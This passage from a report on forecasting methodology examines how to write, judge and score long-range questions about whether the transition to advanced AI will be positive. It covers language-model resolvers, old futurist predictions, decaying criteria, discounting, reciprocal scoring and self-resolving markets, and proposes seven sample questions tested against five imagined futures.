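About 96% of the questions were good enough to resolve, and the models resolved about 95% correctly. The first figure may be a little high. Within its margin of error, as many as 8.4% of questions could need annulment, which is no better than Metaculus's rate of about 8%. When expert forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions beforehand, they rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. That is compatible with the 96% figure, because an ambiguous question can still be easy to resolve if the unclear part of its wording doesn't apply to what happens.

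The models tended to make errors when facts were behind search forms or deep in long PDFs, and when they had to confirm that something obscure hadn't happened. A lack of news reports is good evidence that the US hasn't attacked Greenland, because everyone would hear about an attack, but it is weak evidence that the US Treasury hasn't added five names to a sanctions list.

They also tended to answer questions that should have been annulled. The system annulled one of the three such questions. The Gemini agents on their own wouldn't have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, partly because they accepted search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. Three cases are very few, but this weakness is worrying in a judge of vague questions, where "the text doesn't determine an answer" may be the right verdict.

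There are several reasons not to expect 95% accuracy on questions about the long-term effects of AI. The questions used to measure that accuracy were short-range and selected partly for being easy to resolve, and the relevant news reports and web pages were still available. Most importantly, an expert could find the right answers and compare them with the models' answers. If a model labeled the company's rule "positive", nobody could mark that as right or wrong without first settling the argument about values.

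The prompt might then matter a great deal. Two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed with each other on 70 factual questions, but each disagreed with the differently prompted agent on about 100. A model judging whether a future was good might also change its verdict when someone rephrased the instructions, and a model trained by the company could hardly be neutral about it.

A question writer could choose an AI model as the judge now, fix its instructions, and publish its verdicts on a hundred imagined futures. Forecasters would then know quite well how the model judges different outcomes, an advantage over future historians, whose judgments can't be tested in advance. Someone would still have to preserve the model and, decades later, give it a fair account of what happened.

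### How would they judge the company's world?

If the question said only "positive", the verdict on the company-run world of 2060 would probably depend on who judged it. The table gives each judge's likely verdict.

| Judge | Probable verdict |
|---|---|
| Platform staff | Annulled |
| The question's author | Whatever the author's values imply |
| Token holders | The answer they expect other voters to choose |
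| An expert council | Depends on which members vote |
| A survey of the public | Yes, if people are as content as they seem |
| Historians | None for a long time, unless the company employs them |
| Language models | Depends on the training and the prompt |

None of these judges would be wrong about the facts, so a writer who leaves "positive" undefined and names a judge has chosen a standard of value without stating it.

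The writer can reduce this problem by leaving fewer questions to the judges. Staff or language models can settle factual questions, such as whether a country held an election or how long people live, with a human checking anything obscure. A council or survey then has to decide only the remaining question of value. The council's members should publish verdicts on imagined futures in advance, including some like the company's, so that forecasters can learn their standards.

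Resolving the question to the share of judges who say Yes would also help. If 60% of a council calls the transition positive, the outcome is 0.6, and someone who forecast 55% gets a Brier score of (0.60 − 0.55)², or 0.0025. A split council then doesn't have to pretend to agree, and one member changing sides can't flip the outcome from 0 to 1. But a forecast of 60% would mean the expected share of judges who say Yes, and someone would eventually report it as a 60% chance that AI will go well, a mistake FRI made with its own survey.

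## What goes wrong when a question stays open for decades?

By the time someone judges a question written decades earlier, its wording may no longer fit the world and its sources may have disappeared. Forecasters may also have had little reason to try. Attempts to grade old forecasts give some idea of how serious these problems are.

### Grading old forecasts

Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how much it could rely on forecasts that look ten or more years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched old forecasting studies for an answer but mostly found them hard to learn from.

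One reason was vague wording. A forecast from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Another from the same year was that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. If this refers to what became the internet, the decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Muehlhauser points out that a vague forecast can still be graded if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. A transition that killed everyone could be graded this way, but the company-run world of 2060 could not, because reasonable readings of "positive" would give different answers.

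Volunteers who graded the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts counted the vague ones. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the predictions about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, rated them separately. Years later, 34 people graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, and Slashdot reported the results in *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*.

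| Graders | True or weakly true | False or weakly false | Cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers, for 2009 | 42% | 46% | about 12% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 30% | 57% | about 13% |
| 34 volunteers, for 2019 | 24% | 67% | 10% |

Kurzweil's own assessments of his predictions were 102 correct out of 108 and 127 out of 147, or 94% and 86%.

The graders marked only about one prediction in eight or ten "cannot decide", but they were instructed to work out for themselves what words like "many" and "routinely" meant, according to a companion post also called *Assessing Kurzweil*. The "cannot decide" column therefore leaves out predictions that a volunteer could grade only by choosing a threshold that Kurzweil hadn't given. Differences in these thresholds probably explain some of the 12-point gap between the first two groups, who had nearly the same instructions.

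Individual graders disagreed too. On a scale from 1 ("true") to 5 ("false"), the standard deviation of the grades for a 2019 prediction was 0.97 on average. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, and 2 if half the graders said "true" and half said "false". They agreed completely on only five predictions, all of which they graded false, including one about routine three-dimensional phone calls. They disagreed most about the prediction that a student's lack of a computer would be "rarely an issue".

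The number of predictions in a text can be unclear. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true. Kurzweil scores 50% if these count as two predictions, but 0% if they count as one.

Arb, a research firm, graded older predictions from the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Across the three writers, 171 were correct, 218 were incorrect and 69, or 15%, were "ambiguous/near-miss". That share ranged from 10% for Heinlein to 21% for Asimov. The category mixes vague predictions with clear ones that nearly came true, so it doesn't show how many were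 too vague to grade.

Most of these predictions had no clear date. Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions, so some of the 218 may have missed a deadline their author never set. Karnofsky, who commissioned the work, didn't always agree with the scores.

Language models can now do some of this grading, with similar disagreements. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, had a language model find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. Ten of the predictions it found matched ones on Arb's list, and it gave seven of those the same score as Arb did. Spicer had adjusted the prompt a few times to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so seven out of ten may slightly overstate the agreement. The number of predictions the model found varied from 12 to 17 between runs.

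Questions about concrete events have done better. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked experts to estimate the chance that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons or have their borders change within 5, 10 or 25 years. The questions were still clear enough to grade after 25 years, and he and his colleagues published the long-range results in 2023. Specialists had beaten generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

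### How exact criteria decay

Even exact wording can become ambiguous when the world changes. In 1987, a forecaster predicted that 52.0% of women aged 15 to 64 in Germany would be registered as employed in 1990. Muehlhauser considers this forecast precise enough to judge, but East and West Germany united in October 1990. The forecaster presumably meant West Germany, but someone grading only the text would have to choose which Germany to count, and a much larger share of women had jobs in the East.

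In other cases the wording stays clear, but nobody publishes the number needed to resolve the question. A 1967 forecast predicted the US population aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers who later tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from age 15.

A data source can also stop publishing before a question's first deadline. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome for two decades. Metaculus used the series for tournament questions about the cost in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122, but the institute's published figures end in 2022.

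One remedy is to list fallback sources in order of preference, but a fallback may measure something else. For example, the prices companies advertise for sequencing a genome aren't the same as the institute's estimate of what the work costs. A writer can also tell the judge to use "the closest comparable estimate", but that restores some of the discretion that exact criteria were meant to remove.

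A source can keep publishing while the measurements behind it get worse. In early 2025 the US government cut off funding for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which supplied much of the world's data on child deaths in countries without reliable registers of births and deaths. International agencies can still publish a figure for every country every year, but with fewer surveys they have to rely more on statistical models. A question about infant deaths would still resolve on time, and forecasters might not notice that they were increasingly predicting a model's output. The resolution criteria could require a minimum amount of recent survey data, which would prevent this but make annulment more likely.

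### When the poverty line moves

Redefinition is harder to guard against, because the source still publishes a figure under the same name. In June 2025 the World Bank raised its extreme poverty line from $2.15 a day in 2017 prices to $3.00 a day in 2021 prices. Its count of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million, or from 9.0% to 10.5% of the world's population. That change came from the new line and from revisions to some of the underlying data made at the same time, not from people becoming poorer.

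A question on whether extreme poverty was below 10% in 2022 would have resolved Yes on the World Bank's old figures and No on its revised ones. The bank had already changed its poverty line in 2008, 2015 and 2022, so anyone writing a poverty question for 2060 should expect several more changes.

The writer can keep the definition of poverty fixed by asking about $2.15 a day in 2017 prices. This works for now because the World Bank's website lets people calculate poverty at any line they choose, but the bank has no duty to support 2017 prices forever. The Metaculus tournament included a question about people living on less than $10 a day in 2011 prices. The bank has since moved away from that price basis, so grading the question for 2023 already means reconstructing it.

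Alternatively, the question can use whatever the bank calls extreme poverty when the question resolves. Someone will then always publish an answer, and the poverty line may keep up with changing ideas of poverty. But forecasters will have to predict the bank's decisions about the line as well as people's incomes.

A third option is to link the two series using a year that appears in both. Suppose a question asks whether poverty on the old definition will be below 5% in 2040, and by then the bank publishes only the new series, which shows 5.5%. In 2022 the old figure was 9.0/10.5, or about 86%, of the new one. Applying the same ratio gives:

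5.5% × 9.0/10.5 ≈ 4.7%

The question would resolve Yes, but this assumes that the ratio stayed the same for 18 years, and the ratio depends on how many people have incomes between the two lines. With several changes in a row, the errors could easily add up to more than the 0.3 points that decided this example.

If a platform updates a question's criteria when something changes, everyone who has already forecast on it answered a different question. Accounting rules also need frequent updates, as *Systematizing Epistemics*, a post about resolving forecasts, points out, but a regulator can change them for next year's accounts. A partial solution is to state in the original text who may change the criteria and for what purpose, and to record the forecast before each change. The end of the Loebner contest showed that criteria for AGI need these provisions too.

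### When the platform closes

Intrade, once the best-known prediction market, stopped trading in March 2013 after finding irregularities in its accounts, and never reopened. The forecasting site that CSET launched in 2020 has survived, but under other names and operators.

Suppose a platform has a 2% chance of closing in any given year. The chance that it survives the 274 years until Metaculus's question about a positive transition is due to resolve is:

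0.98²⁷⁴ ≈ 0.4%

Halving the yearly risk to 1% raises this to only about 6%.

The platform can deposit the question, its discussion and its forecasts in several public archives, and name an organisation to take over if the platform closes. Historians could then compare the forecasts with what happened. But an archive won't pay prizes, and the successor organisation may not want to spend money resolving somebody else's question. Forecasters who doubt that anyone will score them have weak incentives long before the platform closes.

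### Thirty cents for the right answer

The old studies also often gave forecasters weak incentives, because it is hard to take much care over an answer that nobody plans to look at again. Muehlhauser found that many of the studies had no concrete plan to check their forecasts, and that apparently not even the most famous ones he saw had ever been checked by the people who made or funded them.

A prize helps less than one might expect. Suppose somebody promises $1,000 to the best forecaster on Metaculus's question, payable in 2300. If money grows by 3% a year, the prize is now worth:

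$1,000 / 1.03²⁷⁴ ≈ $0.30

If a day of research would raise someone's chance of winning by ten percentage points, the research is worth three cents to them. If the prize were paid in 2060, the research would be worth about $37, which is still low pay for a day's work.

Discounting also makes it unprofitable to correct mistaken prices. Suppose a market on a disaster by 2100 is at 20%, and a trader is certain that the real chance is 3%. They can buy a No share for 80 cents and expect it to pay 97 cents on average, but over 74 years that return comes to about 0.26% a year. A savings account would pay more, so the price can stay far too high even if everyone knows it is wrong.

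Some prediction markets now pay interest on money in open positions, which largely solves this problem for questions a few years away. For the 2300 question, the organiser could invest the $1,000 now, and it would grow to about $3.3 million at 3% a year. The forecaster would have to trust the fund to survive 274 years of wars, thefts and changes in the law, and would have to care who got the money after their death. Long Bets, a site for long-term wagers, sends winnings to a charity the bettor has chosen, which may suit people who care about a cause that will outlast them.

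### Forecasting only the worlds with a payout

As Parallel warns, nobody can collect points for correctly forecasting extinction. This also distorts forecasts of a positive transition.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 50% chance of a positive transition, a 30% chance of a bad one that people survive, and a 20% chance of extinction. The honest answer to "Will the transition be positive?" is 50%. But the forecaster will receive a Brier score only in the first two cases, so to get the best score they should choose the forecast *f* that minimises:

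0.5(1 − *f*)² + 0.3*f*²

The answer is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%. They have simply left out the futures in which nobody gets a score.

This can even put forecasters in the wrong order. Someone who gives a positive transition a 20% chance, a bad one 10% and extinction 70% should enter 67%. On the site, this person would look more optimistic than the first forecaster.

If everybody answered this way and the platform had an honest estimate of the chance of survival, it could correct the forecasts by multiplying them by that chance (62.5% × 80% = 50%). But the scoring rewards people for saying that survival is certain, so an honest estimate is hard to get. Many people on Metaculus probably answer honestly anyway, because they care about the subject or haven't thought about the incentive, and we can't correct the forecasts without knowing how many do.

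The forecaster Linch Zhang has given several reasons for distrusting Metaculus's figures on extinction. People have no incentive to do well on these questions, the feedback is terrible, and some users have joked about deliberately entering low numbers. Zhang also thinks people are bad at judging such risks, and says one of his own comments arguably changed the site's estimates by about 10%.

That last point could be a good sign, since forecasters should respond to arguments. But a persuasive comment can move an extinction forecast for years whether or not the comment is right, whereas forecasters who follow a bad argument about next month's inflation lose points a few weeks later.

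Bettors can avoid the problem by having the optimist pay first, so the pessimist can spend the money even if he turns out to be right. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030.

You can't infer Yudkowsky's probability of doom from the terms, though, because the bet is partly a loan. If he could earn 3% a year after inflation, $100 would grow to $147 over the 13 years, and he would break even if the chance of doom were 27%. At 5% a year, the break-even chance would be about 6%. For a bet running to 2100, the interest rate would matter far more, and the debtor would almost certainly die before the debt was due.

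### Reciprocal scoring

Another approach is to score forecasters now, against something other than the outcome. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Tetlock proposed a method called reciprocal scoring in 2021. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The organiser recruits two groups of skilled forecasters and keeps them apart.
2. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group.
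3. The organiser scores each prediction by how close it came to that median, and pays people straight away.

Suppose the other group's median for a positive transition is 48%. Someone who predicted 55% gets a squared error of (0.55 − 0.48)², or about 0.005, and someone who predicted 80% gets about 0.10. Neither has to wait until 2300 to be paid, and the payment doesn't depend on whether humanity survives that long.

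The method relies on forecasters believing the other group is competent and trying to find the truth. If they don't know where that group might go wrong, their best guess at its median is their own best estimate of the answer. Careful research then helps them predict the median, because the other group is presumably doing it too.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in two studies. In the first, people forecast questions whose answers would soon be known. Those working under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those whose rewards depended on the real outcomes. In the second, separate teams of superforecasters gave similar estimates of how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19 in the United States. Nobody could check these estimates, because that would require seeing what happened both with and without each policy.

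The first study is good evidence that the method motivates people to make an effort. But on short-range questions, both groups can usually find the same polls, prices and past rates. On AI risk, they might instead share an error, and the method would reward them for it. It also discourages forecasters from using an insight they expect the other group to miss, such as a serious danger that no one else has noticed.

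The choice of the other group also matters a lot. If the XPT had scored its AI experts on how closely they predicted the superforecasters' answers, an expert who knew that the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.38% would have scored best by entering that figure, even if they believed the experts' 3%. The XPT avoided this by asking people for their own beliefs separately from their predictions of what others would say. This meant people earned nothing for their own beliefs about the distant future, although they may be more careful about a question after working on it for a reward.

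Squared error is also a poor score for such small probabilities. The penalty for answering 3% when the median is 0.38% is only 0.0007. An organiser who cares about the difference between one chance in 33 and one in 260 needs a score that measures ratios.

Reciprocal scoring can make a vague question worse. In the earlier example, 100 forecasters agreed about the future but read "positive" in two ways, so half entered 70% and half entered 25%. If they knew about the split and had to predict the median of a similar group, they would all enter 47.5%, and readers would lose the wide range of forecasts that might have warned them the question was ambiguous.

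### Markets that resolve themselves

A self-resolving market applies a similar idea to a sequence of forecasts. The crudest version pays traders according to the market's own closing price, so if everyone expects it to close at 90%, buying at 80% is profitable regardless of the facts. Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen published a more careful design in 2023:

1. The first person gives a probability, which everyone can see.
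2. A random draw then decides whether the market ends. With a 5% chance of ending each time, it would last for about 20 forecasts on average.
3. If the market continues, the next person looks at all the earlier forecasts, adds what they know and gives a new probability.
4. When it ends, the last forecast takes the place of the real outcome. The market scores the earlier forecasts against it, except for the final few, whose authors get a fixed payment.

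One way of paying people is to reward each for the improvement they made. Suppose someone moves the forecast from 50% to 60%, and the market ends at 70%. In logarithmic scoring, their reward is:

0.7 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.09

If the market ended at 40% instead, they would lose about the same amount.

The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts, so they should know at least as much as anyone before them. If they are honest, their forecast is a reasonable substitute for the true answer. Because the ending is random, nobody knows they are last until it is too late to take advantage of it.

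Srinivasan and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, so nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. But their proof doesn't rule out other equilibria. If everyone expects the others to leave the forecast at 50%, nobody gains by moving it. Metaculus's forecast of a positive transition has been near 50% for well over a year, and a self-resolving market couldn't distinguish a forecast based on evidence from one based on habit.

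The proof also assumes that everyone is answering the same question. If the last forecaster has an unusually strict idea of "positive", everyone before them is scored against that. A person with two accounts could also cheat by moving the forecast with one and keeping it there with the other. The people who get a fixed payment have no financial reason to be careful, even though the market uses one of their forecasts as the answer.

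A platform can reduce these problems by tying some rewards to facts. It could mix long-range questions with others that will resolve within a year, and drop people who do badly on the short-range ones. Forecasters can see the dates, though, so they could research the questions for 2027 and still guess what others will say about 2100.

Random checks would be harder to evade. After forecasting closed, the platform could randomly pick one in twenty long-range questions for an expert council to study at length, and multiply the rewards on those questions by twenty. Forecasters wouldn't know which questions would be picked, so they would have a reason to predict the council's verdict on all of them. This would be an improvement if the council had far more time and information than the forecasters, though its verdict on a question about 2100 would still be a forecast.

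## What would a usable set of questions about a positive transition look like?

The seven questions in this section are illustrations written for this report, and no platform runs them. They replace "Will the transition to advanced AI be positive?" with a trigger, a condition about mass death, four statistical indicators and a panel vote. Testing them against five imagined futures shows where their answers conflict and which question needs rewriting.

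### Lessons from 76 questions about AI

Parallel published its list of failure modes together with a database of 76 questions about AI progress, and rated each question on how well it avoids those failures. One question with a high rating asks whether a neural network will score at least 70% on a high-school maths exam by 2021. In that short form, the answer depends on whether anyone bothers to run the test. The full criteria therefore accept any of three things:

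- a credible report of such a score on a set of problems that DeepMind published in 2019
- a council of experts judging it 95% likely that a competent lab could build such a model if it tried
- a result on another benchmark that the council is 95% confident is equally impressive.

The trigger question below borrows the use of several routes to Yes. Parallel admitted that even the maths question has a weakness, because the top model on any benchmark ranks first partly because it happens to suit that benchmark, so its score exaggerates progress. Parallel knew of no good general remedy.

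Thresholds can also be badly chosen. Parallel's example is whether world investment in AI research will be below $100 trillion in 2021. That is roughly what the whole world produced that year, so the answer was obvious. Another example, adapted from a real tournament question, is whether an incident in the South China Sea will kill anyone by 2018. The question was presumably meant to be about military conflict, but the answer would also have been Yes if a warship had accidentally run over a fishing boat and killed someone.

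Parallel also quotes a standard from Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, that an indicator should almost always resolve Yes if the important event happens and No if it doesn't. If *E* is the event and *Y* is a Yes on the indicator, P(*Y* | *E*) and P(not *Y* | not *E*) should both be close to 1.

Many of the 76 questions improved because forecasters argued about them. A writer should therefore publish a draft and collect objections before opening the question, since Metaculus strongly discourages changes once a question is open. Parallel's *Scalable, collaborative resolution standards* (2019) suggests that each question cite a numbered version of its dictionary, so that later improvements to a definition don't change questions people have already answered.

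### When to read the figures

The "trigger year" is the first calendar year that meets the criteria of question 1. The indicators cover the fifth and twentieth years after it, and the resolver looks up each figure three years after the end of the year it covers. If the trigger year is 2035, the first figures cover 2040, and the resolver looks them up on 31 December 2043.

The wait is there because agencies revise recent figures. The World Bank (2025) raised its estimate of extreme poverty in 2024 from 10.0% to 10.3%, and six months later the World Bank (2026) raised it to 10.4%. The World Bank's *Data Updates* page also shows that the estimates for 2026 were corrected two days after they came out. Population figures take longer to appear. The UN updates them every two to three years, according to *New UN population projections* (Nater, 2024), and in September 2026 its website still listed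 the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

### Question 1: Will advanced AI arrive by the end of 2060?

- Criteria: Yes if either of two things happens. (a) World GDP, adjusted for inflation, is at least 10% above its level in any earlier year. (b) At least six of nine members of a council of AI researchers and labour economists think it at least 95% likely that AI systems on sale that year could do 90% of the computer-based work people were paid for in 2025, as well as a typical worker and at no greater cost.
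- Source: for (a), the World Bank's World Development Indicators, which it updates several times a year. For (b), the council's yearly published vote.
- Fall-back: for (a), the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook*, which comes out every April and October. For (b), a new council appointed by a national academy of sciences that the question names in advance.
- Edge cases: recovery from a slump counts only once output passes its old peak by 10%. A boom with some other cause counts, because nobody could separate the causes reliably. The resolver takes both years' GDP from the same edition, so a change of price base can't meet the threshold.
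- Annulment: annul only if both routes have lost their sources and their fall-backs. If the answer is No, annul questions 3 to 7.

Growth in the best years since 1960 was between 6% and 7%, so 10% would be new. The rule about slumps, which works like the one in the XPT's growth question, will rarely matter. Altiorem's *Counting what counts* notes that world output shrank only in 2009 and 2020 between 1980 and 2025.

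A second route is necessary because people disagree widely about growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares growth scenarios ranging from the historical trend of about 2% a year to 30% or more. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that growth will stay at 5% until everyone suddenly dies. A trigger based on growth alone would miss both that future and the company-run world of 2060. The growth route is still useful when AI has plainly changed the economy but the council can't agree or has run out of money.

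### Question 2: Will the world avoid mass death until twenty years after advanced AI arrives?

- Criteria: No if, in any five consecutive years from 2027 onwards, deaths worldwide exceed the UN's 2024 projection for those years by more than 1% of the population at the start. The last year that counts is the twentieth after the trigger year, or 2060 if question 1 resolves No.
- Source: the UN's *World Population Prospects*, which comes out every two to three years.
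- Fall-back: the International Database of the US Census Bureau.
- Edge cases: low birth rates don't count. The cause of the deaths doesn't matter. Digital people don't count as population or as deaths.
- Annulment: if a disaster stops the statistics, use any published estimates of the death toll. Annul only if credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

One percent of the world's 8.2 billion people is 82 million, about as many as died in the Second World War and far more than died of COVID-19. A 1% threshold would include a war that killed several hundred million people, which the XPT's 10% threshold would exclude.

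The UN's 2024 population projections cover 237 countries or areas and run to 2100, late enough for any trigger year up to 2060 (United Nations, *Launch*, 2024). U.S. Census Bureau projections also run to 2100, for more than 220 countries. The question counts deaths rather than population decline because the population may well shrink for harmless reasons. In IntelliNews' *World population set to peak decades sooner than previously projected*, a UN official puts the chance of a peak this century at about 80%.

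Ignoring the cause repeats the South China Sea problem, since a natural pandemic could produce a No, but it seems better than asking a resolver to decide whether AI was to blame for a war. The count starts in 2027 because a disaster could come before people agree that advanced AI exists.

### Question 3: Will the share of people living on less than $8.30 a day fall sharply?

- Criteria: Yes if the share is at least 20% lower in the fifth year than in the trigger year, and at least 50% lower in the twentieth. The two readings are separate questions. The line stays at $8.30 in 2021 prices.
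- Source: the World Bank's Poverty and Inequality Platform, which it updates twice a year.
- Fall-back: the World Inequality Database, which researchers update yearly, linked to the old series through a year that appears in both.
- Edge cases: if the bank adopts a new line or new prices, the resolver still uses $8.30 if the platform allows it, and otherwise links the two series. Free services don't count as income.
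- Annulment: annul if surveys less than five years old cover under half of the world's population.

The World Bank's *PIP data update on March 24, 2026* (2026) describes data for 172 economies. Roughly half the world lives on less than $8.30 a day. The bank's lowest poverty line, $3.00 a day, would be too easy to rise above in a rich world. The news site Nukta quotes the bank as calling that line "an extremely low bar".

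### Question 4: Will people live longer than the UN projected in 2024?

- Criteria: Yes if world life expectancy at birth is at least one year above the UN's 2024 projection in the fifth year after the trigger, and at least five years above it in the twentieth.
- Source: *World Population Prospects*.
- Fall-back: the life tables of the World Health Organization, which it updates every few years.
- Edge cases: life expectancy reflects death rates in a single year. If an epidemic or war takes more than a year off it in the year of the reading, the figure still stands, because the disaster is part of the outcome.
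- Annulment: annul if neither organisation publishes a world figure.

The old projection serves as a baseline because it extends past trends and doesn't assume a medical revolution. Its figure for life expectancy in the mid-2050s is about 77 years, so if the twentieth year falls then, measured life expectancy would need to reach 82.

### Question 5: Will people have at least as much self-government as in 2025?

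- Criteria: Yes if the world average of the Liberal Democracy Index, weighted by population, is at least as high as in 2025. Both figures must come from the same version of the dataset.
- Source: V-Dem, a research project that publishes the index every year, normally in March.
- Fall-back: Freedom House's yearly *Freedom in the World* scores, also weighted by population.
- Edge cases: a country scores zero if its rulers stop experts from assessing it. Otherwise a dictator could force an annulment.
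- Annulment: annul if both sources have closed for reasons unrelated to repression.

The index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, courts, civil liberties and checks on government. V-Dem normally has five or more experts rate each component for each country, and the score describes the situation on 31 December. Election scores change only in election years, so the index can lag behind a takeover.

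The words "weighted by population" greatly affect the answer. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that democracy in 2025 was back to its 1995 level if countries are weighted equally, but to its 1978 level if they are weighted by population. V-Dem recalculates all past years in each edition, so comparing figures from two editions could show a change that never happened.

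The population-weighted average peaked at 0.39 in 2003 and has since fallen by 30%, to about 0.27. About 74% of people already live in autocracies, so a Yes would only mean that things hadn't got worse. The baseline is 2025 rather than the trigger year because a company or party might seize control before the trigger, and a trigger-year baseline would then already include the damage.

### Question 6: Will households consume at least half of what the world produces?

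- Criteria: Yes if household consumption is at least 50% of world GDP.
- Source: the World Bank's World Development Indicators.
- Fall-back: the UN Statistics Division's national accounts, which it updates every year.
- Edge cases: purchases by AI systems don't count, even if the law treats the systems as persons. Charities' spending on households counts, as it does in the World Bank's series.
- Annulment: annul if countries that produce more than half of world output stop reporting household consumption.

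The figure is now about 56%. This question is included because people might not benefit from economic growth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a future in which human thinking is no longer essential to production. In that future, growth accelerates, but an increasing share of the economy goes to AI and people no longer enjoy the gains.

### Question 7: What share of a panel will judge the transition positive?

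- Criteria: the question resolves to the share of panellists who vote Yes in the twenty-third year after the trigger, using the rubric below.
- Source: the votes and written reasons that the panel publishes. A university named in the question draws 25 people by lot from a public list of 200 historians, economists and political scientists, leaving out anyone an AI company has paid in the past ten years.
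- Fall-back: a second named university, in another country, draws the panel from the same list.
- Edge cases: abstentions don't count. Panellists who reject the rubric must apply it anyway or step down.
- Annulment: annul if fewer than 15 people vote, or if a government or company chose them.

| | Rubric |
|---|---|
| Beneficiary | Everyone alive in the trigger year or born in the next twenty years, including those who have died. Each person counts equally. |
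| Baseline | The world the panellist would have expected if AI had stayed as it was in 2026. |
| Date | The twentieth year after the trigger, including anything that has become impossible to reverse by then. |
| Standard | Vote Yes only if most of these people are healthier and materially better off than in the baseline, and people can still remove their rulers and take decisions back from AI systems without violence. |

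The rubric leaves out AI welfare and people born later. Someone who thinks these matter could write a second rubric and give it to the same panel.

The twenty-five panellists would need more time than Parallel planned for its council of AI researchers. Parallel expected each member to spend about three hours on a batch of questions, plus some overhead, and to vote without having to give reasons. Panellists should have at least several days to judge twenty years of history, and their written reasons would help readers see whether they had followed the rubric.

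Metaculus couldn't run this question if the panel resolved it, because its rules let only staff resolve questions. It could probably ask what share the panel will announce, since staff would then resolve the question by looking up a published number. The other questions fit its rules more easily. Metaculus allows questions about deaths, as long as they concern people in aggregate.

### Five futures

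Four of the test futures have a trigger year of 2035, so the twentieth-year readings describe 2055.

In the first scenario, broad prosperity, the economy grows by 10% a year, nearly everyone shares in the gains, and elections work. The second is a version of the company-run world in which the company makes sure that nobody is poor. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) compares rulers who no longer need people's labour to rulers of states that depend on oil or mineral revenue, who have less reason to grant freedoms.

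In the third future, people gradually lose influence but nobody is killed. Economic growth reaches 20% a year. Elections are free and governments obey the courts, but AI systems run the firms and ministries, and no elected politician could take back control of their decisions. Most output goes into building more machines.

In the fourth future, somebody uses AI to design a virus that kills 400 million people in 2044. Governments then bring the technology under control, and by 2055 the survivors are healthy, free and rich, with growth of about 4%. In the fifth, AI progress stalls in 2028.

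The table gives the twentieth-year answers, using the criteria as first drafted.

| Question | Broad prosperity | Company in permanent control | Slow loss of influence | Catastrophe, then recovery | AI stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. No mass death | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Less poverty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Annulled |
| 4. Longer lives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Annulled |
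| 5. Self-government | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Annulled |
| 6. Household consumption | No | Yes | No | Yes | Annulled |
| 7. Panel | Mostly Yes | Mostly No, if free to vote | Mostly No | Mostly Yes | Annulled |

Poverty and life expectancy don't distinguish between any of the four futures with advanced AI. They would still be useful if AI made people poorer or sicker, but none of the five futures includes that.

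In the catastrophe future, question 2 is the only one whose answer indicates a bad outcome. Even the panel question resolves Yes, because the rubric's test is whether most people are better off, and the 400 million who die are less than 5% of the population. Some panellists would reasonably find it monstrous to vote Yes. But anyone who wants to know whether AI will lead to mass death can look at question 2.

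The fifth-year answers are much less informative because they would show only the company's takeover. In the catastrophe future, they describe 2040, four years before the virus. In the slow-loss future, growth might have reached only 5% by then, and households would still be consuming just over half of output.

An early measurement can also be too pessimistic. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, points out that the Industrial Revolution eventually raised average incomes, but only after many people's living standards had stagnated for decades.

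### Revising the household question

Question 6 fails Dafoe's standard, because it gives the best future the same answer as the slow loss of influence. The reason is that fast growth requires a lot of investment. If an economy's capital (its buildings, machines and so on) is worth *k* times its yearly output and wears out at a rate *d*, then to keep growing at a rate *g* it has to invest this share of its output:

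*k*(*g* + *d*)

Suppose *k* is 3 and *d* is 5%. At 3% growth, the share is 3 × (0.03 + 0.05) = 24%, which is close to today's figure. At 10% growth, it is 45%. Government services take about another 17%, which leaves 38% for households. The first draft would therefore resolve No in a world where almost everyone was doing very well.

At the 20% growth of the slow-loss future, investment takes 75% and households are left with 8%. So the revised criterion is:

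- Criteria: Yes if household consumption is at least 30% of world GDP.

Broad prosperity now passes and the slow loss of influence still fails. The other answers in the table don't change.

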